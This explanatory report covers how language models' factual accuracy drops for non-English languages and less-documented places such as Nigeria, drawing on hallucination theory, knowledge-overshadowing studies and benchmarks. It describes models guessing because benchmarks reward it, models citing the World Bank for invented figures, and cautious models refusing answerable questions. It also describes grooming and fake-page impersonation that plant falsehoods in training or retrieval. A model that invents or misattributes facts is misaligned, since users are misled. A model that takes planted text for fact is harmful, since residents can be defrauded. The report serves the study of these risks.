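# Uneven Factual Coverage Across Languages and the Risk of Manipulation

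## What uneven factual coverage is and how it could expose people to manipulation

Uneven factual coverage means that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give correct answers about some countries, communities and people much more reliably than about others. A model's factual coverage of a country, community or set of entities is how much it knows about them, where knowing something means giving the right answer when someone asks. An entity is the particular thing a question is about, such as a person, place, organisation, work or event.

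Models' factual coverage tends to be thin outside the English-speaking world, and many models also answer less reliably when asked questions in languages other than English. Both gaps cause ordinary mistakes. They could also make deception easier, so that someone asking about a town council that few websites describe would be easier to mislead than someone asking about the US Senate. This risk is a hypothesis that does not follow from the gaps alone, and several things would have to go wrong in sequence for it to happen.

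### Where a model's facts come from

A model gets most of its factual information from training. Developers collect an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the correct token slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts one at a time. Thousands of pages stating that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria will make "Abuja" a likely answer however the user words the question, but a single page naming the land registrar of a small town will barely change the weights.

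A model's prior is the answer it leans towards before it sees any text on the matter. Its prior is strong for the capital of Nigeria. For the registrar, the prior may favour dozens of plausible names about equally, but the model can still state one of them confidently. The alternative is to abstain, which means saying that it does not know.

The model uses the same weights for all languages, so it can answer in Yoruba, a language of south-western Nigeria, with a fact that appeared only in English in its training data. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. A shortage of Yoruba text therefore does not necessarily leave Yoruba speakers without facts, although any given fact may not transfer.

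Many chatbots can also look things up through retrieval, in which software turns the user's question into a search query, fetches documents, and puts passages from them into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. This helps with recent and obscure topics, but a search can only return what somebody has published. A query in Yoruba will tend to match pages in Yoruba, unless the system also searches in English. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources are so scarce that poor ones dominate the search results.

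Anyone can fill a data void on purpose. Grooming means publishing large amounts of false text so that models learn or retrieve it. The same page may appear in search results this week and in a training collection next year.

### How uneven the written record is

Outsiders cannot count the Yoruba pages in a current commercial model's training data, because developers no longer publish the data's composition. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes most commercial models as trained primarily on English and Western-centred web text, but its direct evidence comes from the last model whose developers disclosed this information. Outsiders can instead measure the sources developers draw from. Wikipedia is a convenient one because it publishes its article counts.

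| Language | Speakers, 2026 (millions) | Wikipedia articles, December 2026 | Articles per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 | 7,274,000 | 4.9 |
| German | 133 | 3,170,000 | 23.8 |
| Turkish | 94 | 712,000 | 7.6 |
| Hindi | 611 | 173,000 | 0.28 |
| Swahili | 95 | 140,000 | 1.5 |
| Hausa | 94 | 122,000 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba | 53 | 41,000 | 0.78 |
| Amharic | 78 | 16,000 | 0.20 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 121 | 1,700 | 0.01 |

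The speaker totals are estimates by Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and include second-language speakers. Turkish and Hausa have about the same number of speakers, but the Turkish edition is nearly six times as large. German has 10% more speakers than Nigerian Pidgin and about 1,800 times as many articles. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about Nigeria, makes the same comparison and reports that well-supplied languages have between ten and a thousand times as many articles as Nigerian languages with as many speakers.

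Websites are also unevenly spread across languages. On 15 August 2026, English was the language of 49.5% of sites, Spanish of 6.0% and German of 5.9%, according to *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) by W3Techs, a firm that surveys how websites are built. W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements* (2026) put Hindi, which has over 600 million speakers, below 0.1% in May.

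Correcting these numbers would not close the gaps in the table, but the exact ratios mean little. The website survey covers mostly the home pages of heavily visited sites, which probably inflates English's share; estimates of that share for the whole web run from 20% to 50%. Article counts can overstate coverage in smaller languages. The Waray edition of Wikipedia, in a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, has 1.27 million articles, or some 350 per thousand speakers, but a program generated most of them and only around 80 people are active there. Speaker totals can overstate how many people depend on a language. Of the 121 million speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, 116 million have another first language, so many of them could ask their questions in a different language.

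The collections that developers train on lean the same way. Common Crawl, an organisation whose free archive of web pages is often used to build training sets, has acknowledged that its data have always leaned towards English. FineWeb2, a large multilingual training collection, holds over 4 billion documents in languages other than English. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that Russian makes up 13.3% of these documents and French about 7%, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%.

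The amount of training text also varies widely among African languages. For *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) pooled three collections of text covering 20 of these languages and got 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa, 258 million of Yoruba and 93 million of Oromo. They trained the model several times on the same text for the languages with less text, because no more was available. They also point out that text in such languages often covers fewer subjects, which matters for facts at least as much as volume does. For example, a language can have plenty of news and scripture online but almost nothing on land law.

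A language with little digital text to train on is usually called a low-resource language. There is no single cut-off. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) sorts languages into six classes by how much text they have in a Common Crawl collection. Languages in the top class have over 50 gigabytes each, while those in the bottom class have less than 5 megabytes and no Wikipedia edition. By this kind of measure, a language with tens of millions of speakers can rank below one with a few million.

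Text also covers some subjects more than others, whatever language it is in. *Alignment Debt* reviews mapping studies which found that, among Wikipedia articles tied to a place on the map, a large share are about North America and Western Europe, while much of Africa has sparse coverage. A Nigerian who asks every question in perfect English is therefore still affected by uneven coverage.

### A missing fact or a weak language

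Afolabi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure using the question "What was Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023?" The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates stayed as they were in that year. Suppose someone asks a model this question in English and then in Yoruba.

If the English answer is right and the Yoruba answer is wrong, the error is a language effect, because the model can give the fact in English. If both answers are wrong because the model lacks the figure in every language, the error is a knowledge effect, and asking in better Yoruba or switching to English will not help.

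One question is not enough to tell which of the two is at work, because a model may give the right figure by luck or answer differently the next day. Researchers also cannot test every language, so they tend to treat failure in English as a sign that the fact is missing, reasoning that English has the most text. That seems fair for national statistics but less safe for strictly local matters, where the only written source might be in Yoruba and the English answer might be worse.

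The two effects expose different people and need different remedies. A Londoner who asks in English about a Nigerian town is exposed to the knowledge effect. A Yoruba speaker who asks in Yoruba about British visa rules is exposed to the language effect, because the rules are widely covered on the English web. If she asks in Yoruba about her own town, she can be exposed to both. Filling in missing facts requires new text or documents to look up, while reducing the language effect requires better transfer of facts the model already has.

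### Four wrong answers about one official

In a fictional Yoruba-speaking town called Odanla, the land registrar is Mrs Bisoye Akinwonmi. Her only mention online is in one notice on a government website. A resident who wants to register a plot asks a chatbot who the registrar is, how to reach her and what registration costs.

The chatbot replies that Mrs Akinwonmi took office in 2017 after a career in the Ministry of Works, and adds a telephone number. No document supports the date, the career or the number. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

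On another day the chatbot describes a better-known Akinwonmi, a commissioner in Lagos, and quotes the Lagos fee. Every detail is true, but of a different person and place. This is substitution, where the answer is about a different, usually better-known, entity or jurisdiction than the one in the question. It can be harder to catch than an invention because a user who checks the details will find that they are real.

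Now suppose a fraudster builds a page headed "Odanla Land Registry, Office of the Registrar" and puts his own WhatsApp number on it. The chatbot searches, finds the page and gives out the number as Mrs Akinwonmi's. This is impersonation, which means passing as a real person or institution. The term includes cases where a model presents a fake source as the real one.

Finally, a property developer who wants cheap land publishes forty articles, under the names of ordinary-looking news sites, stating that Mrs Akinwonmi has cancelled all land titles from before 2010. The chatbot repeats the story and frightened owners sell. This is manipulation, a deliberate attempt to change what people believe or do by deceiving them.

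Hallucination and substitution are errors the model makes on its own, however harmful they are. Manipulation by definition involves someone who means harm, and impersonation nearly always does, although a chatbot could innocently mistake a parody account for the official one. The categories also overlap. The fraudster's page is manipulation through impersonation, while the developer's false story about the registrar can mislead people without anyone posing as her. A dishonest person can also exploit an innocent error. If a chatbot keeps inventing the same web address for the registry, somebody can buy that address.

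### The chain from thin coverage to harm

For thin coverage to make people easier to manipulate, four things have to happen in order:

1. Thin coverage leads to a wrong answer, or to a right one that the model holds only weakly.
2. A false claim or a false identity gets into the answer.
3. The user believes it.
4. The user acts on it.

As a probability, the risk to one user along this path is a product:

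P(harm) = P(weak answer) × P(falsehood enters, given a weak answer) × P(user believes it, given that it entered) × P(user acts, given belief)

A made-up example shows why evidence on one link is not enough. Suppose the four values for questions about Odanla are 0.6, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.003, or three users in a thousand. If the chance of a weak answer is 0.1 instead of 0.6 for a well-covered city, and the other values are the same, the risk there is 0.0005, one sixth as much. But suppose most people in Odanla know the registrar by sight, so that only one in ten believes a strange story about her, rather than one in two. The town's risk falls to 0.0006, almost as low as the city's, although the model's coverage of Odanla has not improved.

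Each step in this chain can fail in a similar way. A model that has little information about a topic may decline to answer, or retrieval may find the one good page. An attacker may see no profit in targeting a town of a few thousand people, though the town's obscurity also makes the attack easier, because forty articles can crowd out a single government notice but would go unnoticed among millions of pages about the US Senate. A fluent answer in their own language may persuade people, but those who have seen a chatbot mangle that language may trust it less on everything. Many people would also ask a neighbour before paying a fee or selling land.

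The claim is also comparative. People spread falsehoods about famous politicians too, and models with excellent coverage can repeat them. A successful deception in a low-resource language therefore proves little unless the same trick would have failed in English or on a better-known target. The product omits deception that succeeds despite good coverage. It also includes harm from a model's own inventions, which are not manipulation unless somebody exploits them.

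Different kinds of study provide evidence about different links between uneven coverage and manipulation. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, can show how often a model is wrong and about whom. Experiments change one thing at a time, such as adding a false document, and can show what causes a model's answers or a reader's beliefs to change. Audits put a structured set of questions to a deployed chatbot from outside and grade the answers, so they show what the public could have received on those dates. Case reports can establish that someone was deceived, but seldom how common such deception is or whether thin coverage caused it.

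## Theory: why rarely mentioned facts are answered wrongly

The first step from thin coverage to harm is a wrong answer to a question that few pages address. A theorem about language models explains why they invent answers to such questions. Separate experiments on "knowledge overshadowing" explain why a model may give a famous fact instead of an obscure one.

### Counting the facts that appear once

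Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a base model makes false statements. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text, in pretraining, but has not yet gone through post-training, in which developers adjust its behaviour. The limit holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

The proof uses an older statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose someone reads birthday notices from a huge pile in random order. The estimated chance that the next notice names someone new is the share of notices read so far that name a person who has appeared exactly once. If that share is 40%, the next notice has about a 40% chance of naming someone new.

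A base model imitates the text it learned from, so it too will state new people's birthdays about 40% of the time. It has no information about those dates, and 364 of the 365 possibilities are wrong, so nearly all of these statements are false. The model may perfectly recall the birthdays it saw once, which matter here only for estimating how many it never saw.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

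err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the share of the base model's answers that are wrong.
- N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer, counting repeats.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N.
- E is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). For birthdays it is 364.
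- δ is miscalibration, a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text.

They also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to almost exactly sr, so the limit is a tight one.

Suppose two invented countries have 1,000 mayors each, and the training text contains 1,000 statements of mayors' birthdays for each country. In the first country, 50 of those statements give a mayor's birthday that appears nowhere else in the text, compared with 400 in the second. The singleton rates are therefore 5% and 40%, which are also the model's rough minimum error rates for the two countries. One model can have both minimums because Kalai and Vempala's result allows a separate one for each type of fact.

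These floors are rough because they leave out the correction terms. With 1,000 statements, the term containing N is about 2.4, more than the maximum possible error rate of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same proportions in 100 million statements, that term shrinks to 0.015, and the floor for the second country is about 38% if the model is calibrated.

The theorem also assumes that people ask about each mayor as often as the text mentions that mayor, but residents of small towns ask about mayors the text rarely mentions. Suppose all 1,000 statements about a third country concern the same ten big-city mayors. The singleton rate and the floor are then both zero, but the model has learned nothing about the other 990 mayors. A low singleton rate is therefore poor evidence of good factual coverage, and the error rate on questions about small towns can be far higher than the floor.

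### How much rests on the assumptions

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its training score by rescaling them. In OpenAI's 2023 tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

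However, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept the original assumptions about facts but dropped the one about calibration. They showed that any model that makes statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, make false ones. More training data does not prevent this as long as the model keeps making such statements.

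The theory assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone work them out. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, but sums can be calculated. Many local facts lie in between. For example, the fee at Odanla's land registry might follow a statewide schedule, in which case a model could guess it with better than even odds. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studied unseen facts that follow patterns. The researchers trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results too recent for the models to have seen. Models made more correct proposals when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. So the floor probably overstates errors on local facts that resemble facts elsewhere.

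Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test of the bound. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate (the share of statements seen only once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. In the same proportion, the country with a 40% singleton rate would see about 20% false answers. These results are compatible with the bound because it subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. False statements also increased with the singleton rate in larger models fine-tuned (trained further) on short biographies, but the size of the effect varied a good deal between models. The theory is therefore better at predicting which country will have more errors than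 at predicting the exact error rate in either.

### Why models guess when they could abstain

A model can avoid this minimum error rate by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that stores the answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. Pretraining would therefore not produce it, though post-training could produce something like it. For the second country, ideal abstention would replace a 40% rate of wrong answers with a roughly 40% rate of non-answers, which are unhelpful but don't mislead anyone.

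Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model. Letting a model search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

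*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. The paper also tests a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did the number of correct answers, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the fix.

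One proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Guessing a birthday at random would lose about three points on average.

The incentive to guess matters most where coverage is thin. A model seldom needs to guess a country's capital, but in the example it would face about eight times as many unknown birthdays in the second country as in the first. Models differ widely in how they handle such questions. On *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that do not exist, the open-weight models Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers 73.3% and 7.3% of the time, respectively. Models that abstained more on non-existent things also tended to abstain more on real ones.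 A cautious model may therefore refuse to answer a question about an obscure official it could have identified.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact appears many times in its training text, if a similarly worded fact appears more often. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this knowledge overshadowing. The researchers tested OLMo-7B because its training text is public, so they could count mentions. When they asked it for outstanding black scientists, it listed white and Asian scientists and an actress. The combination they asked about had 15,204 mentions, far more than the theorem's facts, which appear only once, but the more common combination had 120,650.

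*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, sets out a notation for the effect. Suppose the training text states 500 times that "The fee to register land in Lagos is 50,000 naira" and five times that "The fee to register land in Odanla is 8,000 naira". The numbers are invented, and the lengths count each word as one token.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
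|---|---|---|
| X_share | Words common to both statements | "The fee to register land in … is" |
| x_a, x_b | Words that tell them apart | "Lagos", "Odanla" |
| Y_a, Y_b | The two answers | 50,000 naira, 8,000 naira |
| P | Mentions of the common fact divided by mentions of the rare one | 500/5 = 100 |
| L | Length of X_share plus x_b, divided by length of x_b | (7 + 1)/1 = 8 |
| S | Size of the model | Number of weights |

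Overshadowing occurs when the model receives X_share with x_b and returns Y_a. In this example, the model quotes the Lagos fee when asked about Odanla. HR is the probability of that error, and RR is the probability that the model correctly gives the Lagos fee when asked about Lagos. The measure of overshadowing is R = HR/RR. If the model quotes the Lagos fee in 90% of answers about Lagos and 36% of answers about Odanla, R is 0.4.

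The law relates R to each variable while the other two stay fixed:

R = α log(P/P_c)  
R = β log(L/L_c)  
R = γ log(S/S_c)

The remaining symbols are constants that the researchers fit to data. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in a variable adds the same amount to R. For example, R might be 0.2 when P is 10 and 0.4 when P is 100. Doubling the mentions of Odanla's fee from five to ten would then halve P from 100 to 50, but R would only fall from 0.40 to 0.34. A few extra pages about a small town would therefore lower R only slightly when there is far more text about Lagos.

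Zhang and colleagues derived the law by training models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, with P ranging from 2 to 100. They then fine-tuned models with between 160 million and 13 billion weights on invented facts written in ordinary language. The law predicted the resulting hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. In the earlier experiments, Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate on questions about where invented events took place was 51.2% when common facts outnumbered rare ones by ten to one, and 74.4% when the ratio was a hundred to one.

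The linear trend cannot continue indefinitely. On random sequences, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of a hundred to one, and the real ratio between a major city and a small town may be much larger. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the finding that larger models overshadow more may not extend to current ones. Outsiders cannot calculate P for a commercial model without its training text, and the evidence from widely used chatbots consists of single examples. For instance, one Qwen chat model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a very famous African researcher in machine learning.

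Overshadowing differs from ignorance because the right fact may still be in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's answer probabilities with and without the distinguishing word, then favoured the answers that depended on it. This raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on their synthetic test from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training. The method could not have recovered facts that the model had never learned. The two theories also predict different mistakes. If a fact is missing, the model should invent an answer, such as a date, whereas if a better-known fact overshadows it, the model should give the better-known fact instead. It is an empirical question whether the wrong answers of deployed models favour better-known entities.

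### From rare facts to rare languages

Neither theory is about languages, and what the once-seen bound implies for them depends on whether a translation counts as another mention of the same fact. Kalai and Vempala count facts by meaning, so many documents can express the same fact, and a translation is another mention of it. The 2025 theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, so, read literally, a Yoruba sentence and its English translation would count separately.

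Counting facts by meaning rather than separately in each language can make a large difference to the floor. Suppose the training text has 1,000 statements in Yoruba about British visa rules, and 400 of them each give a rule that appears only once in Yoruba but fifty times in English. The floor for questions in Yoruba is 40% if each language is counted separately, but zero if statements are counted by meaning, because then none of those rules is a singleton. Real models presumably fall between the two, depending on how many English mentions improve a model's answers in Yoruba as much as one Yoruba mention does. The theorem does not give that number, which can only be found through experiments on cross-lingual transfer.

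The theory applies more directly to the knowledge effect. A fact about Odanla that appears once in Yoruba and nowhere in English is a singleton whether we count mentions in Yoruba alone or in both languages together. If most facts about a place are this rare, the bound predicts many errors about it in every language, including English.

Overshadowing is harder to extend across languages, because the law depends on shared wording and was tested on English sentences and random tokens. A question in Yoruba shares few tokens other than names with an English page about land fees in Lagos, so if only wording matters, English pages should not interfere much with the answer. But if the model represents the two languages similarly, the Lagos fee could displace Odanla's in a Yoruba answer even if no Yoruba page mentions Lagos.

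## Benchmarks: missing facts versus weak languages

To separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of a weak language, researchers have to ask a model for the same fact in several languages, and for the same kind of fact about a country on which it is usually accurate. Most benchmarks before 2026 did only one of these.

### Benchmarks that varied the language or the country

The first large tests asked models for facts in many languages. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used sentences with a gap to fill, such as "Punta Cana is located in …", in 23 languages. Models of the time filled under 15% of the gaps correctly even in English and Spanish, and under 5% in some languages with little digital text, including Marathi and Yoruba. Almost half of the facts that models recalled came out in only one language. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) covered 53 languages and reported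 a clear gap between English and Japanese, although Japanese has plenty of digital text. These models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The lasting result is that a model can give a fact in one language and fail to give it in another.

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested 14 open-weight models on about 800 questions in 13 languages. Each answer was one of 13 countries. The researchers compared questions asked in the language of the correct country (such as Arabic for a Saudi artist) with the same questions in the other languages. The best model, Llama-3-70B, was wrong 2.4% of the time in the matching language and 9.9% of the time in the others. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 10.0% and 45.8%.

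The researchers conclude that models often store facts separately for each language. Some of the difference could have a simpler cause. If an unsure model guesses the country where the question's language is spoken, it will be right whenever that country is the answer and wrong otherwise. Spelling also matters. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but mistook the city's Hindi spelling for Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil. The models did relatively well in Swahili and Turkish, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to the Latin alphabet they share with English.

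Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, kept to English and varied the country. They asked 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for 11 World Bank statistics about each of some 200 countries. If a is the model's figure and b the true one, the error is

|a − b| / max(a, b)

In the test by Moayeri and colleagues, a model that puts a population of 200 million at 150 million has an error of 0.25. The average error was about 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. All 20 models showed regional gaps, and the 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich. Some models cited the World Bank as the source of figures they had invented. The researchers left out the 11% of questions that yielded no usable number, including those where a model abstained, so their measure does not penalize abstaining.

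Later benchmarks found the same disparity with other kinds of fact. *TiEBe* (2025) has over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and every model tested recalled events in some regions much better than in others. On *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian topics. The disparity also exists within countries. *CARTE* (2026) reports that models are more accurate about the region around Paris than about the rest of France.

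A low score for a country can also reflect how a model answers rather than what it knows. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models with yes-or-no questions about local expressions. Eight did best on Spain, and the average score was lowest for Equatorial Guinea and Chile. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries largely because it hardly ever answered yes.

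### The same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States

NaijaFacts, published by Afolabi and colleagues in November 2026, varied both language and country. Native speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics and translated them into English. Each question has versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with answers from that country's official statistics. With three countries and five languages, each of the eight models answered 1,500 questions from memory.

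| Language of the question | Correct on the UK (%) | Correct on the US (%) | Correct on Nigeria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.9 | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.2 | 35.1 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 34.2 | 33.5 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 27.5 | 26.6 | 11.2 |

In English, the models answered about half of the British and American questions correctly but only a fifth of the Nigerian ones. Language cannot explain that 30-point gap. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered the Nigerian score by 9 points, so Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge had more than three times the effect of language.

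The "three times" figure depends on the unit, because a model that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 percentage points. In proportion, switching from English to Yoruba removes 44% of the correct answers about Nigeria and about the same share for Britain and the United States. Switching from Britain to Nigeria removes 59% of the correct answers in both English and Yoruba. The knowledge effect is still larger than the language effect, but by about a third. The effects also multiply. A question in English about Britain has a 49% chance of a correct answer, compared with 11% for a question in Yoruba about Nigeria.

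These averages combine models that behave very differently. The next table gives the percentage of Nigerian questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
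| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

With only 100 questions per cell, a score of 28% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so GPT-5.6's lead in Igbo over English could easily be chance. The larger differences are real. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered questions about Britain and the United States in Nigerian languages, their scores were between 6 points lower and 3 points higher than in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored around 30 points lower, a loss of about two-thirds of their English scores. Language therefore has little effect on the strongest models' scores, but they still do much worse on questions about Nigeria. The top three scored between 66% and 79% on British and American statistics, and none scored above 31% on Nigerian statistics in any language.

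Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether models knew the Nigerian facts but could not express them in the local language, by asking questions in the Nigerian languages and requesting answers in English. The average score changed by less than 2 points in every language. They infer that a model that fails on a Yoruba question does not know the fact. That inference is too strong, because the model still had to understand the Yoruba. Asking the questions in English raised the score from 11% in Yoruba to 20%, so the models knew some facts that they did not give when asked in Yoruba. But they still missed about 80 of every 100 Nigerian questions in English, compared with 89 in Yoruba, so roughly nine in ten of the Yoruba errors would probably have remained in English.

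Britain and the United States score almost the same, although there is far more American than British text online. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from this that online prominence cannot explain Nigeria's deficit. But the scores would fit equally well if extra repetition stops helping once a statistic appears on enough pages, and both countries are past that point while Nigeria is well short of it. That would also match the theory that models get rarely mentioned facts wrong in every language.

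### Models adapted to Nigerian languages

Developers made two of the eight models by further training Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on African languages. N-ATLaS comes from the Nigerian company Awarri and the Nigerian government, and its extra training included about 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. AfroLlama-V1, from the health organisation Jacaranda Health, had no extra training in Igbo and answered none of the Igbo questions correctly.

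Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Nigerian languages does not teach it facts about Nigeria. The low scores support this, but the comparison is unfair to the small models. N-ATLaS averaged 9.2% across the four Nigerian languages, the same as Qwen3, which is about 30 times larger, and higher than Mistral Large 3, which is over 80 times larger. The researchers did not test Llama 3 8B, the model N-ATLaS was adapted from, so these results don't show how much the extra training added. It may have improved the model's language skills a good deal without supplying the missing facts.

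### Famous facts and official figures in 54 countries

To see whether Nigeria was typical, Afolabi and colleagues built English question sets for all 54 African countries and gave the 6,689 questions to Claude Opus 5. It answered 95.8% of the questions on culture correctly, 97.7% of those on politics and 26.0% of those on statistics. Overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%.

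A model can therefore know the capital and president of an African country and still get its birth rate wrong three times out of four. A benchmark of famous facts would make coverage of Africa look nearly complete. The culture questions here are mostly about prominent things such as landmarks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of everyday culture in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

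Afolabi and colleagues think that the form of publication explains the poor results on statistics. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. A model may have seen a report and learned little from its tables. This is a conjecture, since nobody trained a model on the same figures in both forms. The explanation is also incomplete, because British and American agencies publish tables too. Journalists and researchers probably repeat those agencies' figures in ordinary sentences far more often. If the explanation is right, looking up the official tables should help more than further training on general text, which retrieval experiments could test.

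Some of the weakness is a general difficulty with numbers, not specific to Africa. Afolabi and colleagues cite an earlier test on US counties in which models answered 56.8% of narrative questions correctly and under 15.5% of numerical ones. But this difficulty cannot explain the gap between countries, because the British and American questions in NaijaFacts require the same kinds of number.

The Nigerian questions also have weaknesses. Eighty-one of the 100 come from one document, the Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024, so there are fewer independent facts than questions. The survey's final report came out only in 2025, and some of the models' training text may have been collected too early to include much discussion of it. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation for the poor results because the models did equally badly on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions draw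 on that census.

Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, and no human checked the grades. This matters less for short numbers than it would for essays. A bigger problem for judging the risk to users is that refusals counted as errors, and models were instructed to reply with only the answer. Models therefore did not give false answers to all of the 80% of Nigerian questions they missed in English, and they might have given fewer false answers if they had been free to express doubt. These results don't show how often models invent answers when they can write at length.

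### Exam questions from 86 countries

People ask about much more than national statistics. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from school and university exams, professional certificates and local licences such as driving tests. The paper also uses GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English and sort the questions into four types. The table shows average scores for the four commercial models in the study: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7.

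| Type of question | Example of a topic | Correct in the original language (%) | Correct in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| Answer depends on the country | A speed limit | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| Widely documented fact about a place | A major historical event | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| Locally embedded fact | A traditional instrument | 69.3 | 60.8 |

These models were 14.5 points less accurate on locally embedded facts than on widely documented ones, and the gap for the open-weight models was 14.4 points. Models thus lose accuracy on local knowledge even when asked in the local language.

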